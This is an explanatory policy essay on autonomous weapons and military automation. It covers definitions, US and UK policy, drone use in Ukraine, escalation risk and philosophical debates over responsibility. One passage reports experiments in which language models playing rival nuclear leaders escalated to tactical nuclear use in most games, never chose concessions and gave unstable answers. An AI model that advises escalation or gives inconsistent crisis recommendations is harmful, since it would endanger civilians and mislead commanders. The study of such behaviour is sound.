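# Military automation policy: can armed forces modernise their weapons and keep human oversight?

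## What are autonomous weapons, and what are governments choosing between?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Some types have been in service for decades. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need new international rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that limits or prohibits weapons that are needlessly cruel or have indiscriminate effects.

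Autonomous weapons are one part of military automation, which also includes weapons that steer themselves towards a target a person has chosen, and software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. For all of these, the policy question is whether a state can modernise and still keep human oversight. Modernising here means developing and fielding newer weapons with more automated functions. Oversight means all the ways people direct, check, limit, stop and answer for a weapon, from its design to the investigation after an attack.

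### The steps of an attack

To carry out an attack, someone has to find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, strike, and then assess the effect. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Machines can now do some of each step, though they are much better suited to some steps than others.

Software is well suited to finding targets. Drones, satellites and radio intercepts produce more material than analysts can look at, and software can search it and flag what looks important. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired US general Joseph Votel recalled that his staff often left much of their information unused because they had too few analysts. The Maven Smart System, a digital map and control platform from the company Palantir, supports this kind of work. Every US combatant command was using it by March 2026, according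 to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

A machine can identify a radar by its signal, or a tank by its shape, by matching it against a stored description. People are harder to identify. Enemark told a British parliamentary committee, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, that detecting something the size and shape of a rifle does not establish who is carrying it or why. Tracking is easier than identification, and radars and missile seekers were following moving objects automatically long before the current wave of AI.

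A machine can also "decide" in the limited sense that it fires when what it senses matches the description its makers or users gave it, but it does not weigh whether the attack is worth making. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argued that AI systems could already rank threats and carry out tasks on their own but could not accurately interpret intent or give moral weight to consequences. The claim about intent may soon be out of date because the field is moving quickly. Striking a target depends mostly on guidance, and guided weapons have steered themselves for generations. To help assess a strike, software can compare images from before and after it, but it still takes investigators to work out who was inside a collapsed building.

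The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated under oath that, in recent fighting, US forces used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours, or roughly one target every three minutes. Former commanders told Task & Purpose that the AI mainly sped up the analysis of when and where to strike, and that people still made the decision.

Annett and Giordano recommend asking which of a machine's functions are autonomous, and within what limits, rather than whether the whole machine is. A drone can take off, navigate and land by itself and still leave the choice of target to a person. The functions that matter most are selecting a target and attacking it, which diplomats and lawyers call the "critical functions". A device can perform both without AI if its trigger is simple enough.

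### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, gives the most detailed official definitions. It defines an autonomous weapon, in nearly the words used above, as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." ("engage" means attack).

The directive defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons as a subset of that class. They choose and attack targets by themselves, but are designed to let an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

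A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do other tasks unaided, such as finding, identifying and prioritising possible targets, timing the shot and homing in. A particular column of enemy tanks on a road counts as a specific group, so a weapon sent to attack it is semi-autonomous. The same weapon is autonomous if it is sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

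Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and leave the attack to people. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to targeting software that is separate from any weapon.

Much of the public debate instead uses the vocabulary of the "loop". *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) gives the usual meanings. A human in the loop must approve each use of lethal force. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, and a human out of the loop can do neither once the system is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these terms to the American classes: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and weapons with full autonomy have a human out of the loop.

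US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

### Five examples

| Example | Who or what selects the target | Class | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
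| Naval mine | The mine's trigger | Autonomous, though Directive 3000.09 excludes mines | Out of the loop |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode | The gun's radar and computer | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | The munition | Autonomous | Out of the loop |
| Drone that homes in on a chosen target after losing its radio link | The operator | Semi-autonomous | In the loop for the choice, but unable to stop the drone once the link fails |
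| Software that lists suspected fighters | A person, working from the list | Decision-support system | In the loop |

A naval mine lies in the water until a passing ship sets it off, by touch or through its noise or magnetic field, without anyone choosing that ship. This is the basic problem with autonomous weapons in its simplest form. The retired officer Dean Korsak made the point to Task & Purpose about land mines, which cannot tell friend from foe and are hard to control or recall once in place. The American directive excludes mines, which leaves open whether a device that explodes on contact "selects" a target.

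Warships carry close-in guns because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. In automatic mode, the gun detects the missile, tracks it and opens fire while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. It shoots at objects rather than people, usually over open water. Few participants in the debate worry about it, although it clearly meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

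Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle over an area and then crash into a target. One example is the Israeli-made Harpy, which attacks radars. Enemark explains that, once activated, it surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives at the source and explodes, without needing a link to an operator. It cannot exceed a set flying time or leave a set area. These limits do not protect people who walk up to the radar while the Harpy is in the air, because it apparently cannot detect them and abort the dive.

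The operator of the homing drone selects a particular vehicle on a screen, and the drone locks on. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone completes the attack alone. The directive treats homing in on a selected target as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. If the drone lost that vehicle and searched for another like it, it would count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore be harder to stop than an autonomous one, since nobody can halt this drone after it loses its link, while a sailor can halt the autonomous gun.

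The fifth example does not attack anyone by itself. The best-known case is Lavender, the AI-assisted system that Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. A person decides whether to act on the names such a system produces, so there is a human in the loop by definition, whether that person spends an hour or a few seconds on each name.

### Why the definition matters

Creutz notes that states have no common definition of autonomous weapons. Much of the disagreement in Geneva follows from this, because a government's definition determines how many existing weapons a new rule would affect.

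The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons almost exactly as the Pentagon does. The ICRC (2026) argues that they are a problem because they strike when their surroundings match a general "target profile", so the user cannot know in advance who or what they will hit, or exactly when or where. By this broad definition, autonomous weapons already exist, including the close-in gun and the Harpy.

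Britain long used a much narrower definition. Watts records in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that a military doctrine, which the Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn, reserved the term "fully autonomous" for machines able to "understand higher-level intent" and to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. None of the five examples comes close to meeting that definition. In Enemark's reading, it seemed to cover only systems controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, which allowed the ministry to give an assurance that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Critics said that the standard was so high that perhaps no machine could meet it, and that Britain was using words differently from many other states.

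The British wording has since changed. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, a response from a British weapons-policy campaign group, welcomed the removal of the old language about intent. In 2024 the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. It said Britain has none and that no state should develop them. In February 2026 the ministry described autonomous systems more broadly, as able to "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making", according to techUK's *Call for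 evidence* (2026). That description comes from a review of safety and operating regulations for uncrewed systems in general, and it does not replace the position on weapons.

Britain now judges whether a weapon is fully autonomous by what people do rather than by how intelligent the machine is. That is an improvement, but it leaves the government plenty of discretion. If officials decided that choosing the Harpy's search area and flying time was enough human involvement for a given operation, the weapon would not be "fully autonomous" under the British definition, though it would still be autonomous under the Red Cross's. So when Britain says that no state should develop fully autonomous weapons, it opposes far fewer weapons than the Red Cross would if it said the same.

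Sources also differ on how widely these weapons are used. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that lethal autonomous weapons are "not yet in widespread development", while the ICRC says that weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention are already in use in the air, on land and at sea. Creutz finds it unclear whether "fully autonomous" weapons have yet killed anyone in battle. Reports usually cite a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that allegedly hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. States and manufacturers have been unwilling to say whether such cases count, so the uncertainty is partly about what happened and partly about what "fully" means.

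A broad definition covers defensive guns that hardly anyone wants to ban, so anyone who adopts it needs a further line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. There is still pressure to widen the term. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Some software now treated as decision support would then fall under the rules for weapons. The paper also reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a period that ended in early September.

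### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Its rules on attacks can be summarised as three duties.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they expect. The duty of precautions requires them to do what is feasible to spare civilians: check the target, choose weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

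These are judgements about a particular place at a particular time. Someone firing a rifle makes them at the moment of firing, but someone launching an autonomous weapon has to make them beforehand, and the situation may change before the weapon strikes. The difference is slight for a gun defending a ship on an empty sea, but it could be large for a munition that spends hours over inhabited land. Governments disagree about whether the existing duties are adequate for such cases.

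### The policy choices

Some governments want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons altogether before their use becomes common. Creutz lists African, Latin American and Caribbean states among the leading supporters.

Other governments would rely on existing law, perhaps with a political declaration on responsible use. Creutz puts the United States, Israel and Russia in this group, and the United Kingdom also sees no gap in the law.

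The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its supporters include Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The ICRC's version would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly limit all others.

A state can also modernise under strong national oversight, buying more automated weapons while binding its own forces to rules on testing, human judgement and accountability. A bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 takes this approach. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill stresses ultimate human responsibility and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

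## Why do armed forces want more automation?

Armed forces want more automation because machines react quickly, can keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, make it practical to use cheap weapons in large numbers, and keep soldiers away from the fighting. They also fear that rivals will gain these advantages first. Supporters sometimes add that automation could spare civilians, but the arguments for buying it are mainly military. Most of those arguments support automated steering, defence or analysis, and far fewer require a machine to choose what to attack.

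### Speed

Speed matters most when an enemy weapon is already in the air. Suppose, as an illustration, that a warship's radar detects twenty missiles 25 kilometres away, all flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 83 seconds. If the ship's interceptors need 20 seconds of flight to reach them, an officer has about 63 seconds to approve shots. If the officer needs 10 seconds to check each missile and approve a shot at it, there is time for only six approvals, and the other fourteen missiles get through.

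The crew has other ways to gain time. Three officers working side by side could approve all twenty shots. A radar aircraft that spotted the missiles at 60 kilometres would give a single officer 200 seconds, which is just enough without counting the interceptors' flight time. Most simply, one officer can approve fire against the whole salvo, or switch the guns to automatic and watch. That officer then judges the situation (whether this is an attack, and whether anything else is in the sky) instead of each missile. Giving up the check on each missile is worthwhile over open sea, because very little except a missile flies low and fast straight at a warship.

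Most attacks have no such deadline. Bridges, factories and airfields don't move. Ukraine's long-range drones usually follow planned routes of more than 1,000 points to avoid Russian air defences, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The people who plan these raids therefore have time to choose and check the target. Attacks on moving vehicles fall in between. CSIS reports that a drone's signal can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 to 67 metres. Software on the drone can solve this by steering the last stretch after a person has chosen the truck.

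The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that speed also matters across a whole campaign, because the advantage goes to the side that processes information, commands its forces and strikes faster. The recent American strikes in Iran suggest that AI can greatly increase the pace. But people still made the decisions, so the strikes support the case for decision-support systems more than for autonomous weapons.

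### Radio jamming and the evidence from Ukraine

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. Jammers drown out the radio signals between pilot and drone. CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, where the drone makes its final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones.

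Armed forces want more automation mainly so that drones can finish an attack without a radio link. Terminal guidance lets a drone do this once the pilot has locked on to a target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a terminal guidance module, made up of a camera and a small computer, for about $50 to $100.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack. Jamming had stopped two drones that a Ukrainian pilot sent to hit a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. A second pilot then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He and his navigator checked the building against a map, locked the drone onto it and gave up manual control. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone inside.

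Estimates of the benefit vary. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and DroneXL (2026), a trade site, gives a hit rate of over 70% for Schmidt's drones. The hit rate for manually controlled drones is less certain. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that these drones were hitting 30–50% of the time, and CSIS gives the same range for highly skilled pilots. From that baseline, a 75% hit rate would be a 1.5- to 2.5-fold improvement, compared with the three- to fourfold improvement CSIS reports.

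None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. They come largely from officials, pilots and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting good results. A strike can also count as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Technicians at the front told the New York Times that AI-guided weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The improvement is probably real, since both armies keep investing in the technology, but its size is uncertain and must depend heavily on the pilot, the target and the jamming.

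AI guidance was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with it, out of nearly 2 million in all. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that Ukraine wanted to raise the share from 0.5% to at least half in 2025. Ukraine seems to have fallen well short of that goal. By the end of that year, one supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 modules, but the New York Times still found fully human-controlled drones far more common.

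The technology then spread to longer-range drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI-guided fixed-wing drones began striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring of 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May by drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres. That count does not separate the effect of AI guidance from that of longer range.

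Russia appears to have gone further with a version of its Molniya drone. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that this version has no radio link to jam, although Ukraine has shot one down. Experts believe that an operator sends the drone to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it picks out an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, according to Meduza's (2026) summary of a New York Times investigation. On July 6, 2026, one of these drones failed to get around a building near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

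This account relies on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who examined wreckage. The case is also borderline, because if the tanks at one petrol station count as a specific group of targets, the Molniya is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, since a person chose the station. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a clearer example, described by a Ukrainian manufacturer. The company says that in a single test about two years earlier, ten quadcopters were sent towards the front near Bakhmut to destroy everything they encountered. By its account, they killed two Russian soldiers.

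Jamming is a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has started, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target, because the pilot can usually do that before the link fails. Some drones in the war trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The pilot stays in control to the end, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. The argument for letting the drone choose the target is strongest at long range, where the target may have moved by the time the drone arrives and no link lasts the whole flight.

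### Large numbers at low cost

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure is better evidence for the value of drones than for the value of autonomy, since people were still flying most drones at the end of 2025.

Automation reduces the number of cheap drones needed to hit a target. A drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts per hit (1 ÷ 0.12), while one that hits 75% of the time needs about 1.3. This fits CSIS's report that units can often use one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. If a drone costs an illustrative $500 and the guidance module adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $4,200 to $800. Training is also quicker. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in between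 half an hour and a day.

The bigger promise is that one person could manage many drones. An army that needs a pilot for each drone can fly only as many drones as it has pilots, a limit that doesn't apply to drones that fly themselves. This has yet to happen on a large scale. Developers have linked several drones for closely timed attacks, but when CSIS did its research, swarms that coordinate and adapt together existed only in small experiments.

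Cheap drones can still be an expensive way to hit a target. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, found that only about 10% of long-range attack drones reach their targets even when Russian air defences are saturated or broken through, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At that rate, each hit takes about ten drones. Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reports RUSI's warning that Western forces should not depend on drones as heavily as Ukraine does. Ukraine has too few soldiers and is fighting a larger enemy, but a force with plenty of aircraft and missiles may have better ways to spend the money.

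### Fewer soldiers at risk

CSIS found that Ukrainian officers and manufacturers broadly agreed on the aim of taking soldiers out of direct combat. Ukraine has far fewer people to lose than Russia. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of armed ground robots and drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that were not destroyed returned behind Ukrainian lines.

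However, people steered all of these machines remotely. Remote control already protects the infantry, and autonomy would add protection for the operators. Operators are at risk too. The Bumblebee attack targeted a drone team, so the Australian Army Research Centre goes too far when it describes drones as striking "at no risk to the operator". Operators are harder to find if they can launch a weapon and leave without sending out radio signals, so automation has some value here. Again, most of that value comes from the drone's ability to fly and home in by itself, whether a person or the machine chose the target.

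### Fear of falling behind

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected faster machines to push people into supervisory roles.

Current policy puts more weight on adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI, according to Hiebert's opinion article *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The memo envisaged AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". In June President Donald Trump directed the armed forces and national security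 agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027 and to have the command operating by October 1, 2027, though Congress must authorise a new command of this type. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon cost to build.

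Armed forces want more automation partly to defend against other people's drones. In a November 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time". He told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Bases do need protection from drones, but officials may hesitate to raise sound objections when the rule makes them record the risk of delaying or denying a request and not the risk of approving it too quickly.

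Less is known about China. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. They found prototypes of AI for piloting uncrewed combat vehicles, tracking ships, and identifying and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. Such requests are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it can field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists military AI systems identified from public data for 2019 to 2024. All three Chinese entries (a drone carrier, a patrol ship and a command tool) had reached only the demonstration stage. China may have fielded systems since then, or kept others secret.

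Russia's record is easier to check because investigators take apart the weapons that fall on Ukrainian territory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Lancet as widely deployed. It is a loitering munition that reportedly has some autonomous targeting. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that Russia was starting serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets its operators have chosen. The AI-guided Molniya followed in 2026.

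Ukraine has good reason to fear falling behind, because it already faces automated weapons. The United States' fear rests more on guesses about China's plans. Even when the fear is justified, armed forces still have to decide which weapons to buy, since a defender may gain more from interceptors than from copying the attacker's drones.

### Accidental escalation

Critics worry that fast automated systems could start or widen a war that nobody intended. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. If the other side has also automated its response, the exchange could grow before either government knows about it. AI can also fail in conditions unlike those in its training, and a new border crisis is likely to create such conditions.

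Governments can reduce this danger by allowing automatic fire only against incoming weapons and leaving the first shot across a border to a person. Uncrewed patrols may even calm a crisis, since a lost drone is less of a reason for revenge than a dead crew. Both arguments depend on governments keeping to the limits under pressure, and they may be tempted to break them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they reduce human control.

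Payne also tested how AI models behave in a crisis. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then simultaneously chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in between 64% and 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline.

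The sample is small, and Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. A rule that simulated accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The games had no human players for comparison, so they cannot show whether people would have been more restrained.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test. It put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. No model chose actual use more than 1.9% of the time. These figures are consistent with Payne's, because a long game offers many chances to escalate. For example, a model with a 5% chance of nuclear escalation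 on each turn would escalate that far in more than half of 15-turn games.

The instability of the answers is at least as worrying as their aggressiveness. When models were asked an identical escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, so a commander who asks once may get advice that a second attempt would reverse. Irrelevant details can also change the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a nuclear game in which only the language changed, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

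These experiments tested language models that might advise a headquarters, which are quite different from the software that steers a drone. The results are good evidence against trusting such models with crisis decisions, but they provide little evidence about whether autonomous weapons would escalate a conflict. Newer models may also behave differently.

### Easier wars, arms races and armed groups

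A second worry is that leaders will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die. This is plausible, but it applies to any equipment that protects its user, including armour and long-range missiles. Remotely piloted drones already have most of this effect, so banning only autonomous weapons would not remove it. Few people would ask a government to leave its soldiers in danger to discourage its leaders from going to war, and some countries, such as Ukraine, are fighting wars they did not choose.

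The concern about arms races has more support. Fedorov told the New York Times that AI-powered drones were at the centre of a new arms race, and that Ukraine had to field them quickly in large numbers or risk defeat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty drives the race among countries at peace. Policymakers who do not know how well these weapons work may overestimate them to avoid underinvesting, and rivals then respond to the spending. Governments could even seek out conflicts in which to test the weapons.

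Competition also affects suppliers. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hiebert reports that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day, and that OpenAI said the terms kept its models out of weapons by limiting them to the cloud. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company to cross such ethical lines "starts a race to the bottom".

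Supporters of automation argue that a state that holds back alone does not stop its rivals and may lose to them. This is a fair objection to holding back alone, but it does not show that a state must match every weapon its rivals build, or field weapons before they work reliably.

The hardest objection to answer is the spread of these weapons to armed groups. AI-guided drones appeal to Ukraine because they use cheap parts, including hobbyist computers, and need little training, but this also makes them easy to copy. Export controls have not stopped determined buyers from getting the components. Nvidia does not sell the Molniya drone's minicomputer in Russia, but resellers supply it, according to Semafor.

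Armed groups can already fly drones by hand, so automation would mainly help them resist jamming, which is one of the main defences for airports, bases and public events. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, and at least one widely used guidance system requires a PIN before each mission. These measures make a captured drone less useful, but they do not stop a group from building its own. Ukrainian engineers themselves often start from computer-vision software that anyone can download.

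## Is it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill?

The legal duties described earlier mostly concern who gets killed. Many people also think that letting a machine decide to kill someone can wrong that person, even if they are the right target. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separated the two worries into "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" Improvements in the machines will change the answer to the first question but may not change the answer to the second.

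Two weapons help to test the arguments. One is the automatic gun on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. The other is a hypothetical drone that an officer releases over a city to find and kill enemy fighters, whom it recognises by their appearance and behaviour. It flies for two hours with nobody watching it. The reported test near Bakhmut partly resembled this second case.

### Who answers for a wrongful death?

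The best-known argument against autonomous weapons comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom to charge here. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

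1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, nobody can fairly answer for it.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that making someone answerable for the killing is the least respect an army owes its enemies. If nobody is answerable, the army treats them like vermin. Bereaved families also deserve to know who killed their relatives and why, and courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute.

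Sparrow supports the next premise by ruling out each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could pick wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, it will do things they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander's order did not determine what the machine did. Blaming the machine would make sense only if people could punish it, which would require it to be able to suffer. But a machine that could truly suffer would matter morally as much as a soldier does, so there would be no moral gain in sending it to war in a soldier's place. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to take the blame.

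This famous argument applies to fewer weapons than people might assume, because Sparrow had in mind future machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, because the commander who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. The Harpy and the Molniya drone seem to be like artillery too, since they attack whatever matches a stored description.

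Critics reply that responsibility lies with whoever deploys the weapon, however sophisticated it is. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, turn Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around northern Uganda and armed them. He and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. Generals and politicians who field a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible in the same way. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, also argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign the blame.

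Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it would be unfair to punish commanders for acts they did not control. But his critics can blame the commander for the launch, which the commander did control. If nobody can predict what a weapon will do, that is a strong reason not to launch it. An officer who launches it anyway is negligent, so the weapon's unpredictability does not excuse the launch.

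A commander may have good reason to trust a well-tested weapon that then fails in a way nobody had foreseen. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame, but they think this is normal for engineered things. If a bridge meets a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths are nobody's fault. A company may owe compensation to the few patients who hallucinate after taking its malaria drug, and still have been right to sell it. They argue that it could likewise be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, if regulators set a demanding standard, engineers met it, and commanders kept to the stated limits.

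Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a sufficiently senior person could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would guarantee that victims' families could be told who is responsible. But it would not make that person guilty, and a general who did everything properly and then volunteered to take the blame would be a scapegoat. The idea works better as an incentive, because an official who expects to take the blame will probably insist on better testing.

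The legal gap is harder to close than the moral one. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* for the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) notes that commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known it would happen. They may not understand a weapon's programming well enough to be liable under that test. Victims could sue the manufacturer instead, but they would usually have to sue in a foreign country, and many could not afford to. Heyns's suggested remedies include naming the responsible person before the weapon is deployed, fitting it with recorders, and reviewing the footage after every lethal use. An army that did all this might leave investigators a better record than soldiers usually do.

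Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, extends the reply to weapons that nobody supervises after launch. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Wood argues that people can keep both control and responsibility by setting limits beforehand. For example, if an anti-tank weapon's sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander can also limit where and how long it flies, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and load a list of markings it must not strike.

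A weapon limited in this way extends its user's will, in Wood's phrase, much as a thermostat carries out the wishes of whoever set it. Wood denies that the machine "decides" anything, because it only runs a process whose rules people have chosen. It may hit the wrong thing, but so may a grenade thrown into a building, and nobody concludes that the soldier had no control over the grenade. Wood is more worried about some decision-support systems, because a person who simply defers to a recommendation has stopped making moral choices, even while approving every strike.

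Wood's argument holds only if users understand the weapon, the weapon does not go on learning in the field, and everyone involved is trying to obey the law. Wood also says the argument is not a positive case for using such weapons.

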